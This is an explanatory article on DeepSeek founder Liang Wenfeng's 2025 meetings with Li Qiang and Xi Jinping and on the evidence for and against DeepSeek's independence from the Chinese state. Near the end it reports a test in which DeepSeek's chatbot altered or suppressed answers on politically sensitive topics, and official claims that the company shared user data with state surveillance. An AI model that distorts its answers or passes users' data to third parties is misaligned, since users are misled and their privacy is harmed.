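# Liang Wenfeng's 2025 meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and the dispute over DeepSeek's independence from the Chinese state

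## What happened at the two meetings?

Liang Wenfeng is the Chinese entrepreneur who founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou whose language models became known around the world in January 2025. Early that year he attended two formal meetings with China's leaders in Beijing. On 20 January he spoke at a consultation that Premier Li Qiang held on government policy. On 17 February he was among the guests when Xi Jinping, head of the Communist Party and of the state, addressed the leaders of private companies. Many observers abroad took his presence as the state's endorsement of DeepSeek, and some took it as a sign that the company serves the state. How well the meetings support either interpretation depends on what took place at them, and the public record of that is fairly thin.

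Liang was born in Guangdong province in 1985 and earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. His master's thesis was on tracking objects with cheap cameras. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he began working in 2008 on quantitative trading, in which computer models choose what to buy and sell. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, introduced its first AI-driven strategies in 2016 and, according to Geopolitechs, moved all its investing to AI within a year. Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, a profile for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates the full move to 2021. Biographers also disagree on whether the fund began in 2015 or 2016; the present partnership dates from February 2016. At one point the fund managed more than 100 billion yuan.

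DeepSeek grew out of the fund High-Flyer, which announced in the spring of 2023 that it would build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang discussed the plan that May in an interview, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), and the company was founded on 17 July, which is presumably why some accounts date it to May and others to July. High-Flyer was its only known source of money. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues noted in *DeepSeek* (2025) that the company had taken no outside funding as of late January 2025. It closed its first outside round in late May 2026, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

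Before January 2025, hardly anyone outside the industry had seen Liang, and few photographs of him circulated. He had given two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to Waves, a brand of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. In them he came across as a researcher with little interest in business. He said there was probably no commercial reason to do basic research because the return was so low. When state television showed him at the premier's table, one Chinese reporter wrote that a viewer might take him for a student representative, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025). ChinaTalk is an American newsletter on China and technology, and its writers later played a large part in the argument over DeepSeek's independence.

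### Li Qiang's consultation, 20 January

The January meeting was a symposium (*zuotanhui*), a format in which Chinese leaders hear prepared remarks from invited guests and then speak themselves. Li Qiang held it for the narrow purpose of collecting comments on the draft Government Work Report, the annual policy report that the premier delivers to China's legislature. The legislature would deliberate on the report in March, according to China Daily's *Political Lens* (2025). Regions and government departments had also received the draft for comment, so the guests were one of several sources of feedback.

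Most of what is public about the meeting comes from its readout, the official summary that state media publish afterwards. *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, refers only to "experts, entrepreneurs and representatives" of various sectors and names none of the speakers. The state broadcaster CCTV read a different version on its evening news, which Geopolitechs translated. It lists Liang fourth of nine speakers, after Zhang Hui, Ren Shaobo and Liu Jun and before Wei Hongxing, Chen Xuedong, Chen Hongyan, Du Bin and Zou Jingyuan.

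CCTV gave the guests' names but not their posts, which the newsletters added. Ren is party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang studied. Liu is a senior executive of ICBC, a state-owned bank. Wei chairs AUBO, a robot maker, and Chen Xuedong is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Chen Hongyan works on preserving ancient books, Du is a deputy director of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and Zou is an Olympic gymnast. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models.

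The two newsletters disagree about who Zhang Hui is. ChinaTalk identifies him as dean of economics at Peking University, and Geopolitechs as an executive director of the Bank of China. Peking University's staff page *ZHANG Hui* (2018) describes an economics professor who was then associate dean, and Bank of China's *Board of Directors* lists a Zhang Hui who became an executive director in January 2025, the month of the meeting.

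Zhang is much more likely to be the Peking University economist than the bank president, although no official text gives Zhang's post. The order of the names supports this. The official description of the guests lists experts first, then entrepreneurs, then people from education, science, culture, health and sports. The speakers appear in nearly the same order: Zhang, then Ren, a university man whom ChinaTalk describes as a trained political economist, then three people from business (Liu, Liang and Wei), then an engineer, a librarian, a doctor and a gymnast. A bank president would belong beside Liu Jun, the other banker, but Zhang comes first. The previous year's list, printed in Science and Technology Daily (2024), also opened with an academic, Ma Haitao, whose post as university president appears in the campus newspaper of the Central University of Finance and Economics (2025).

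The readout summarizes nine speeches in two sentences and gives far more space to Li's reply. The guests agreed that the past year's achievements had been hard-won, and they offered suggestions on current problems and the government's work for 2025. Li acknowledged growing uncertainty abroad, called for a more proactive fiscal policy and a "moderately loose" monetary policy, and said that scientific and technological innovation should drive the shift to new sources of growth. He also asked those present to keep reporting on social conditions and public opinion and to offer more policy recommendations. Neither version mentions artificial intelligence, and the only reference to DeepSeek is Liang's name in CCTV's list.

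Images from the meeting support the account that Liang spoke. CGTN illustrated Zhao's profile with a CCTV still of Liang addressing the meeting, and The Star's *Footage shows DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng in meeting with Chinese Premier* (2025) describes images of him speaking with Li and other officials. A Reuters profile, published by Business Recorder as *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, remarked on how young he looked among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. But the symposium took place behind closed doors, and neither Xinhua nor CCTV published the text of his remarks. The official record does not show whether he used his few minutes to talk about chips, open-source software, the economy in general or the wording of the draft.

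### The order of events in January

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made its name abroad, on the same day. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and it performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. Geopolitechs reports that the release came at around noon and that Liang left straight afterwards for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in central Beijing. The symposium began that afternoon. Geopolitechs offers no evidence that DeepSeek or officials timed one event to coincide with the other.

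DeepSeek drew worldwide attention only after the symposium. Within days its app reached the top of the iPhone charts in China and the United States, and American technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, a week after the symposium. That day's Wall Street Journal headlines, collected by The Wire China (2025), include one on chip stocks tumbling as DeepSeek's models raised doubts about American dominance in technology. CGTN published its biography of Liang the same day, and The Star's item on the CCTV footage, by then eight days old, appeared on the 28th. Many readers abroad therefore learned of the market shock and the meeting with the premier at about the same time, and could easily suppose that one had led to the other.

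The foreign market reaction to R1 cannot have prompted Liang's invitation. Li's office had chosen its nine speakers before the afternoon of 20 January, when R1 had been public for a few hours and no foreign market had reacted to it. The date of the invitation is not public, but guests who deliver prepared remarks to the premier need some notice, so the office must also have chosen them before R1's release.

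It is harder to establish why officials had noticed Liang by then. According to Schneider and colleagues, people in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, and Chinese media began asking who the company was after it released V3, the model that preceded R1. V3 is therefore a plausible reason for the officials' interest. They may also have known in advance that R1 was coming, or somebody may have recommended Liang for reasons that were never made public. The chronology rules out only one explanation for the January meeting, that Beijing was reacting to alarm in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street. Liang was famous by the second meeting, and his fame may well have been why he was invited to it.

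### Xi Jinping's symposium, 17 February

The February meeting was a larger and more political occasion. Its subject was the private sector as a whole, which had been through several uneasy years. The headline of Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) shows how the Chinese business press presented it. (Xi had also met entrepreneurs in July 2020, but executives of state-owned companies and foreign investors spoke at that meeting too, so the count depends on what one includes.)

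The fullest official account is the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *民营经济发展前景广阔大有可为*, whose title means roughly that the private economy has broad prospects. Xi attended on the morning of the 17th. Wang Huning, the fourth-ranking member of the party leadership, presided, and Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang were present along with several other senior officials. Six entrepreneurs spoke before Xi did:

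- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, the telecommunications company
- Wang Chuanfu of BYD, which makes electric cars
- Liu Yonghao of New Hope, an animal feed producer
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of Unitree, a robot maker
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, best known for smartphones

Liang was not one of them. The speaker from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, was Unitree's Wang.

In his speech, Xi told the guests that the party's basic policy towards private business "cannot change and will not change", and that their current difficulties were partial, temporary and soluble. He promised equal access to factors of production and fair competition, and he ordered officials to deal with unpaid bills owed to private companies and to rein in arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. He wanted the entrepreneurs to be patriotic, obey the law and, in a passage that the shorter English version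 leaves out, bring their thinking and actions into line with the party leadership's view of the situation and its economic decisions. The published speech addresses private companies in general and does not mention DeepSeek or artificial intelligence.

Neither the Chinese readout nor the English one, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), names Liang, though the Chinese readout ends its list of attendees with unnamed "representatives" of private companies. His attendance is still well established, because other state media reported it. In *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, Guo (2025) wrote for CGTN that video from the broadcaster's parent, China Media Group, showed him there with Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba. The article calls DeepSeek's model "DeepSeek-1" and describes the firm as a specialist in data analysis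 and search, so Guo does not seem to have known the company well. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a China Media Group account on the social network Weibo, also placed Liang at the meeting.

The footage shows the seating, which the readouts omit. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* identifies Liang in the front row with Jack Ma, Pony Ma, Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL, the founder of a milk-powder company, and the heads of an electrical equipment group and a cybersecurity firm. Seating at Chinese official meetings follows rank and favour, so a front-row place was significant for a man of about forty whose company was less than two years old, though such places were not reserved for technology executives. Neither Guo nor Geopolitechs describes a handshake or an exchange of words between Liang and Xi. One of Xinhua's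 photographs shows Xi talking with entrepreneurs, but the caption names none of them.

Huawei's Ren, one of the speakers, told Xi that he had become less worried about China's lack of advanced chip production, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis lists Liang only as present.

The two occasions compare as follows.

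| | 20 January 2025 | 17 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Premier Li Qiang | Xi Jinping, with Wang Huning presiding |
| Purpose | Comments on the draft Government Work Report | Reassurance and direction for private business |
| Guests | Nine speakers from universities, business, science, culture, medicine and sport | Dozens of entrepreneurs, six of whom spoke |
| Liang's role | Speaker, fourth on CCTV's list | Guest in the front row, not among the six speakers |
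| What is documented | His name in CCTV's readout and footage of him speaking; no official text of his remarks | His presence, from state-media footage and a Weibo post; Xinhua's readouts do not name him |

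## What does an invitation show, and how was it read abroad?

Foreign journalists and analysts drew conclusions of very different strength from Liang's two appearances. The weakest claim is recognition, that officials publicly treated DeepSeek as important. Endorsement adds the claim that the leaders approved of the company and held it up as an example. Sponsorship is the claim that public bodies helped make DeepSeek what it is by giving it money, computing power or protection. Control is the claim that public bodies can decide what the company does.

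### The January invitation

In late January, ChinaTalk called the invitation "political recognition of DeepSeek's critical place in China's AI ecosystem" and thought the attention could help or hurt the company. If DeepSeek became a national champion (a company the state favours as its representative in a strategic industry), it might attract government contracts and investors, including state-backed ones, though Liang's interviews made ChinaTalk doubt that he wanted them. DeepSeek might also face more scrutiny. Chinese AI rules had so far been fairly light and mostly about content moderation, but ChinaTalk warned that closer political interest could bring golden shares, which are small state shareholdings with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. ChinaTalk was describing what might happen next and did not assert that the state had already helped DeepSeek.

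Reuters also read the invitation only as recognition, but of something larger. Its 28 January profile, which Business Recorder carried, said the invitation highlighted "Beijing's recognition of DeepSeek's role in potentially upending the global AI order". Officials can hardly have meant that, since they chose Liang before the market shock. Reuters was writing the day after the sell-off and seems to have read the market's reaction back into an earlier decision.

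Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, went much further on the same day. Writing for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, they said that DeepSeek had strong connections with the Communist Party and that its government ties could explain its rapid rise. Their first main piece of evidence was that the authorities in Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023, a status that brings tax preferences and research subsidies. From this they inferred that DeepSeek had government support "at the highest level". Their second was Li Qiang's invitation, which in their view made the company central to the government's plans for economic recovery.

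That is a claim of sponsorship, and the evidence does not support it. A province issued the certificate, and the recipient was the hedge fund. Yam and Ha do not say how much money, if any, High-Flyer or DeepSeek received because of it, and a listing for tax purposes is not evidence of the national leadership's views. The invitation came eighteen months after DeepSeek's founding, too late to have caused the company's rise. Yam and Ha also relayed a Chinese press report in which Liang said that he had no short-term plans to raise money and that he lacked advanced chips, not cash. This fits a company funded by its founder's hedge fund at least as well as one funded by the state. Public bodies may have helped DeepSeek in ways that nobody had reported, but the certificate and the invitation do not establish that they did.

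None of these writers argued that the invitation proved state control, an allegation that OpenAI and some American officials made later.

### Xi's symposium as a signal to business

Coverage of the February meeting was mostly about the private sector as a whole, with Liang as one name among several. On the day itself Fortune (2025) described the meeting as a sign of Beijing's support for private business "after years of turmoil". The turmoil was a regulatory campaign against technology companies that began in 2020, when officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba. (Fortune also had Xi listening to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who is not among the six speakers in Xinhua's readout.)

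In a longer Fortune article the next day, *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, Gordon (2025) reported that analysts saw the symposium as a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, which officials had in practice ended years earlier. Chinese commentators were drawing seating charts to work out who was in favour. Gordon listed Huawei and BYD as national champions and DeepSeek, with the robot maker Unitree, among the "up-and-comers", so even a reporter looking for signs of favour did not yet count Liang's company among the state's established favourites.

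Analysts disagreed about what the leadership wanted from its guests. In a Reuters round-up, Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics called the meeting a tacit admission that the government needed private companies to compete with the United States in technology. He thought officials would probably have preferred the breakthroughs to come from state-owned enterprises and industrial planning. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, saw an effort to guide private companies in a "government-led direction" and would not rule out tighter regulation of AI. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* connects the meeting more directly to DeepSeek, whose success had helped set off a rally in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong. By its account, Xi hoped to use such good news to restore business confidence.

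If Beddor and China Policy are right, the state was using the prestige of companies that had succeeded without much of its help. Yam and Ha supposed instead that official support came first and success followed, and Liang's seat is consistent with either account.

RIETI, a Japanese research institute on trade and industry, made the most detailed study of the guests and counted 31 entrepreneurs. Five of the six speakers ran what it calls "hard tech" companies, in fields such as chips, electric cars and robots. The guests included food producers and a cybersecurity firm but no property developers, and five were born after 1980. Five of the companies, including DeepSeek, were from Hangzhou. The guest list is decent evidence of the leadership's priorities. RIETI also argues that Liang's attendance "demonstrates" that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy, which is a lot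 to conclude from one guest. His attendance fits that view, but the list as a whole supports it better.

### Guests in other years

Premiers hold a consultation on the Government Work Report every year, and earlier guest lists show whom they invite. In January 2018, the speakers included a film actor and a courier from Shanxi province who had sent in a suggestion through the government's website (China's State Council, 2018). A year later, the six speakers included Jack Ma and Chen Tianshi of Cambricon, which makes AI chips (China's State Council, 2019). Li Keqiang, then premier, encouraged them to be blunt, telling them that "Straightforwardness is all right," according to the State Council's longer account. In January 2020, the State Council recorded, Lei Jun of Xiaomi said tax and fee cuts had saved his company 1.2 billion yuan, and the founder of a recruitment website asked for more support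 for flexible employment. These exchanges give some idea of what Liang's unpublished remarks may have been like.

Li Keqiang seems to have invited different groups to different sessions, which would explain why the 2018 list has hardly any business people and the next two consist almost entirely of economists and executives. Li Qiang, premier since March 2023, invites these groups together. Xinhua's *Chinese premier solicits opinions on draft gov't work report* (2024) describes a meeting with the same purpose and categories of guest as the one in 2025.

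| January | Speakers from business | Some of the other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A courier | An actor, a heart surgeon, the national women's volleyball coach |
| 2019 | Jack Ma of Alibaba, Chen Tianshi of Cambricon, the head of a heavy-machinery maker | An economist from the Academy of Social Sciences, a law university's vice-president |
| 2020 | Lei Jun of Xiaomi, the founder of 51job | Economists from the Academy of Social Sciences and Renmin University |
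| 2024 | Robin Li of Baidu | A university president, the swimmer Zhang Yufei |
| 2025 | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Wei Hongxing of AUBO, a senior banker | A hospital doctor, a gymnast |
| 2026 | Yan Junjie of MiniMax, the chairman of State Grid | A choreographer, a badminton champion |

Robin Li, who spoke in 2024, is the most relevant comparison with Liang. His company, the search engine Baidu, had announced China's first rival to ChatGPT in March 2023, and ten months later Science and Technology Daily listed him second among the speakers. Yan Junjie, whose start-up MiniMax builds large language models and had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, spoke two years after Li. Zhang's Yicai report on the 2026 session, *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, states that Yan was only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. That is wrong if Baidu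 counts as an AI company, as it surely should, since it had its own language model by then. If Cambricon is also included, Yan was at least the fourth. Zhang's count is correct only if limited to start-ups whose main business is language models.

At each of the three consultations Li Qiang has held as premier, he has heard from an athlete and from the head of one company that builds large language models, a different company each time. Three years are a small sample, but his office seems to keep one place for the AI industry and another for sport. Officials still had to decide who should fill the AI place, and their choice of Liang for 2025 suggests that they thought DeepSeek was the company most worth hearing from that winter. The invitation was a real distinction, though the place went to MiniMax a year later.

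Xi's symposia with private business are much rarer, so an invitation to one means more. The Wire China described the February meeting as "only the second" of its kind, after one in 2018. SinoInsider's *Analyzing Xi's private enterprise symposium; Qiushi urges love for the Party* counts it as the third by including a July 2020 meeting. The text of the 2020 address, *Speech at a Meeting with Entrepreneurs* (Xi, 2025), supports the lower count, because Xi was speaking in the first year of the pandemic to business in general, including state-owned and foreign companies.

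That leaves the meeting of 1 November 2018 as the proper comparison. The South China Morning Post saw the full guest list of 52 entrepreneurs, and its reporter Wang noted in *The guest list giving a glimpse of Xi Jinping's thinking* that it favoured high-tech companies and manufacturers over property developers. The famous guests, among them Robin Li and Tencent's Pony Ma, listened while ten little-known business owners spoke. Yicai Global's *Private Tech Firms Call on China to Support Industry* places Tang, a founder of the AI company SenseTime, among the guests. Tang complained that China's AI sector lacked overall planning and was too eager for quick success, and he wanted the government to put its limited resources into AI that helped traditional industries. In 2025 most of the speakers were famous, and an economist told Yicai that technology companies made up a larger share of the guests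 than in 2018.

Xi's message had changed less. Newsgd's *Xi stresses unswerving support for development of private enterprises* records that in 2018 he told the entrepreneurs they belonged to "our own family" and promised to protect them and their property. The campaign against technology companies began two years later. Beddor was referring to this history when he said Xi had run "this playbook before".

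### Jack Ma and Robin Li

Jack Ma's career shows how much an invitation's meaning depends on what came before it. In January 2019 he was a prominent businessman in good standing, advising the premier on a draft report. In November 2020 officials blocked Ant's listing, and he dropped out of public view. He spent more than a year outside China before returning in 2023. When he was filmed in the front row at Xi's symposium in February 2025, Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* reported that observers took it as confirmation of his rehabilitation. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Xi's Messages from Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025) treated his presence more cautiously, as a sign of a possible policy change.

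Ma's seat at the February meeting marked a reconciliation after years of disfavour. Liang had no such rift to repair, so a seat in the same row marked a rise in his standing. Ma's case also shows that an invitation gives little protection, since officials stopped the largest deal of his career less than two years after he had been the premier's guest.

Baidu's Robin Li had been Xi's guest in 2018 and spoke at a meeting with the premier in 2024, but he was not seen at the February symposium. Baidu's shares fell 7 percent in Hong Kong that day, and those of JD.com, whose head was also missing, fell more than 3 percent. Investors evidently treat these guest lists as information about official favour. But Baidu's fall may not be due only to the guest list, because the company announced the same day that it would add DeepSeek's model to its search engine, which reflected poorly on its own AI.

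### How far the invitations go

There is a reasonable argument that the invitations show more than recognition. Officials choose the guests, and places are few. January's meeting had nine speakers for the whole country, and February's had 31 entrepreneurs, down from 52 in 2018. Liang had a place at both, four weeks apart. None of the other eight January speakers appears among the February guests whom RIETI, SinoInsider or Gordon name. ChinaTalk pointed out that he was there in January instead of the heads of China's biggest technology companies. In February he sat among fourteen guests directly opposite the leadership, while the founder of Baidu was not seen. SinoInsider reports that state television showed Xi shaking hands with all fourteen afterwards. Xi also told the guests to bring their thinking into line with the party leadership's, and a researcher at the China Enterprise Confederation,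 speaking to Yicai, counted "serving national and social development" among the requirements. A founder sitting in the front row would find it awkward to ignore such instructions.

This is fair evidence of official endorsement, at least by February, but it does not establish sponsorship or control. The two invitations are not independent evidence, because by mid-February DeepSeek was the best-known start-up in China and leaving Liang out would have been stranger than inviting him. Xi's demands applied to everyone in the room and to private companies generally. Feihe, which makes infant formula, had a seat in the same row, and that seat is not evidence that the party decides what goes into its formula.

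The invitations show that the premier's office thought Liang worth hearing before DeepSeek was famous abroad, and that four weeks later the leadership was content to have him seen with the country's leading industrialists. They don't show whether public bodies had given DeepSeek money or chips by then, whether anyone offered them afterwards, or what Liang wanted. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he was wary of government-linked investors because a connection to Beijing could put off users abroad. Shareholder registers, subsidy records and contracts are needed to establish whether the company had state support, and evidence of state control would have to include a case in which officials told DeepSeek what to do and it complied.

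## Was DeepSeek independent of the state in 2025?

On 6 February 2025, between Liang's meetings with Li and Xi, ChinaTalk published *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, an article on how fame might affect DeepSeek. The anonymous contributor, writing as Code Smith, called the evidence of DeepSeek's involvement with the Chinese state "flimsy for now" and said that a single meeting with the premier "does not confirm close government ties". Much of the article is openly speculative. Smith asked what DeepSeek would gain and lose as a national champion, and which developments would show that it was becoming one.

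Some of the likely gains were hard for a hedge fund to buy. Local governments operate much of China's computing infrastructure and could give DeepSeek priority access. They could also provide health, traffic and industrial data for training, and officials might even help the company get around American chip controls. ChinaTalk had already mentioned state investors and contracts in January, and Smith gave the examples of a new 60-billion-yuan state AI fund and the government purchases that built up the image-recognition firm Hikvision.

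However, Smith repeated the January warnings about scrutiny and golden shares, and noted that officials might now hold it against High-Flyer that it had publicly complained about being blamed for market volatility in 2024. They might also impose political study sessions, steer DeepSeek's research or one day tell it to stop publishing its models. Foreign governments would be quicker to ban or sanction a company with state backing.

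Smith used two older companies to show that state favour can turn out well or badly. The computer maker Lenovo won a large national tender in 1996, and direct purchases by the state rose from 21 to 31 percent of its sales. Smith quotes the scholar Douglas Fuller, who argues that these purchases weakened Lenovo's incentive to innovate. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, met President Jiang Zemin in 1994, and the government then gradually dropped policies that had favoured foreign makers of telephone switches. Ren nonetheless declined further loans in 1996 because he feared nationalization. Huawei kept committing at least a tenth of its revenue to research, and it took a loss in 2002 partly to develop 3G equipment that the state was in no hurry to use.

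Huawei's history is a fair reason to take Liang's invitations seriously, since there a meeting with the country's leader did come before years of support. It is also a case of a founder who accepted some help and refused the rest. Smith proposed watching for four signs that DeepSeek was getting the same treatment:

- golden shares or a state representative on the board
- direct public funding, for example from an AI fund
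- preferential access to computing power or data
- major government contracts

These are good tests of support and ownership but weaker tests of control, because Chinese officials can give a company orders without owning a share of it or buying anything from it. Many of those who argued about DeepSeek in 2025 did not separate the question of whether the state had built or paid for the company from the question of whether the state could compel it to do things, although the evidence on each is quite different.

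### Who paid for DeepSeek?

High-Flyer bought the computers before DeepSeek existed. According to Waves, it spent about 200 million yuan on its first AI supercomputer, which had 1,100 graphics chips, and a billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In his 2023 interview, Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said he was talking to others, but that venture capital firms wanted a product and an exit sooner than his research could provide them. The phrase "one of" suggests there could have been another backer, though none is publicly known from that period. Kevin Xu, a technology investor who used to work at the software platform GitHub, said in a discussion that Schneider and colleagues published in early 2025 that Liang had tried and failed to raise venture capital, while some rival Chinese laboratories had to answer to state-backed investors. Liang would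 probably have had less trouble raising money if the state had been quietly supporting him.

By July 2024 Liang had stopped looking for investment. "More investments do not equal more innovation," he told Waves, in the translation by Schneider and colleagues. If they did, he said, the big companies would already have monopolized innovation. This is his own account, and Xu observed that Liang's rare interviews always double as recruiting pitches, but the corporate records are consistent with it.

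The research firm Exovera reviewed those records at the end of January 2025. Its profile, *DeepSeek* (2025), lists two shareholders, Liang with 1 percent and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en with 99 percent. Liang held 50.1 percent of the partnership, and a second partnership, which he shared with High-Flyer executives and others, held nearly all the rest. Including his indirect holdings, Liang seems to have owned about 84 percent of DeepSeek. No public body appears among these owners, so Smith's first sign was absent at that date. A shareholder list cannot show whether the other three were present, because it does not record grants, cheap computing power or contracts.

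Schneider and colleagues concluded more firmly in another ChinaTalk article that DeepSeek "isn't a government front" because it behaved so unlike state-backed industry. It had no plan for near-term profit, gave its models away and, according to Schneider, had no government contracts. This behaviour is the weakest evidence for independence, because a ministry could in principle fund an unusual laboratory and leave it alone. Who funded and owned DeepSeek is better evidence.

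On 13 March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in a submission to the White House office that was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). It named no subsidy, sum, state shareholder or official who had given an instruction, so readers had nothing to check. The passage also does not mention Liang's meetings. OpenAI was an interested party, since DeepSeek was undercutting it on price and the same submission proposed that allied countries ban Chinese-made models that violate privacy and create security risks. Those interests do not make the accusation false.

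In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House's bipartisan Select Committee on China concluded from Chinese corporate filings that Liang kept effective control of DeepSeek through his majority stake. The committee put High-Flyer's initial funding at $420 million. These findings support the case that DeepSeek was independent of the state, at least in terms of ownership.

The committee cited different evidence of state connections. DeepSeek operated in a state-subsidized technology corridor in Hangzhou. Liang had studied under Xiang Zhiyu, an academic whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems. DeepSeek and High-Flyer also had "ties" to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the science ministry considers strategic. The committee did not say what DeepSeek had received from the corridor or what its ties to the laboratory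 were. Xiang's research is not evidence of who financed DeepSeek in 2023. The report does not mention Liang's meetings with Li and Xi, although it covers his university studies.

One of the committee's sources for these links, Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, gives more detail on the high-tech enterprise status that Yam and Ha emphasized. According to Jamestown, the Ministry of Science and Technology gave this status to a High-Flyer technology company in 2020 and again in 2023. That would make it a national award rather than a provincial one, and so a somewhat better sign of central approval than it first appeared. But the first award came three years before DeepSeek was founded, so the ministry cannot have been singling out a language-model company. Jamestown also lists DeepSeek's Beijing company among thirty main drafters of a national data-security standard.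 Technology companies in many countries have this kind of working relationship with regulators.

The committee also accused DeepSeek of copying the abilities of American models and using restricted Nvidia chips. If both charges are true, DeepSeek relied more on American technology than it admitted, but neither would show that the Chinese state had funded it.

High-Flyer very likely received some tax relief, and DeepSeek may have had undisclosed help from local government. But neither OpenAI nor the committee identified a government payment to DeepSeek, and private money is enough to explain how it started.

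### Open source and national pride

Private funding does not settle where a founder's loyalties lie, a question that took up much of Xu and Schneider's conversation. DeepSeek publishes its models as open source, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Xu described a generation of Chinese engineers who had grown up using Western open-source software and badly wanted to give back something Western companies would use. He said they were tired of hearing that Chinese technology was cheap or stolen. He thought the borderless ideal of open source and the engineers' national pride were in tension but could be reconciled.

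Schneider noticed a change in emphasis between Liang's two interviews. In 2023 Liang talked mostly about curiosity and about sharing results so that a few companies would not monopolize the technology. In 2024 he said that China "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding", and that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. In *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, Sun (2025) read the same interviews and doubted that Liang wanted to be "the poster child for China's nation-building project".

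The two readings are compatible, since Liang wanted Chinese engineers to be respected and said little about the party or its plans.

Xu also relayed what he called the most reliable leak from the January meeting, that Liang had told Li Qiang DeepSeek was short of chips and hurt by American export controls. Xu did not identify the source, but the remark matches what Liang had told Waves six months earlier. If the leak is accurate, it shows that Liang described a problem the state might help with, but not that he received help. Schneider thought a partnership with a large Chinese cloud company would get Liang chips with far less trouble than a municipal computing centre would.

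DeepSeek's openness is weak evidence of its independence, because official policy favoured open-source AI. The industry ministry wanted two or three internationally known Chinese open-source projects by 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had promoted open-source AI at the United Nations as a way to help poorer countries. DeepSeek's independence would be tested only if Liang wanted to release a model that officials wanted withheld. Schneider expected officials to restrict releases once open models could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

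### Could the state compel DeepSeek?

The critics have a much stronger case on this question. Chinese law requires companies operating in the country to hand over data when the government asks, as Reuters noted in June 2025. The House committee cited the cybersecurity, data security and national intelligence laws, along with 2023 rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". OpenAI made a similar argument in its submission, alongside its claim about subsidies, warning that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models.

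These legal duties don't depend on who funded DeepSeek or where Liang sat at Xi's February meeting. Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up whose founder has never met an official have the same duties. The legal argument is therefore a reason for caution about Chinese AI services in general, but it cannot show that DeepSeek was closer to the state than its rivals.

There is direct evidence that DeepSeek complied with the content rules. The committee cited a test in which the chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gives the figure as "more than 85%" of responses, without limiting it to sensitive topics. Xu had found that the model behaved very differently when he ran it on his own laptop. He concluded that most of the censorship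 happened in DeepSeek's online service, though some was in the model itself. The state's rules thus affected the service DeepSeek ran more than the copies others ran abroad.

The committee's conclusion about user data went further than its evidence. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored data in China, and security researchers had found code on its login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. The committee conceded that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet it called the app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

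In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond letting them use its open models, and was sharing user information with the surveillance apparatus. The official also said that procurement records of the armed forces and the defence industry referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. The story, which NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, does not mention the two meetings.

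References in procurement records are ambiguous, since an army institute can ask a contractor for software that runs DeepSeek's free model without dealing with DeepSeek. The official gave no evidence for the more important claim, that DeepSeek itself served military research institutes. If true, it would show cooperation, perhaps paid, but the word "willingly" makes it hard to use as proof of compulsion. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later wrote that in 2024 there had been no public indication of military use of DeepSeek's technology, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

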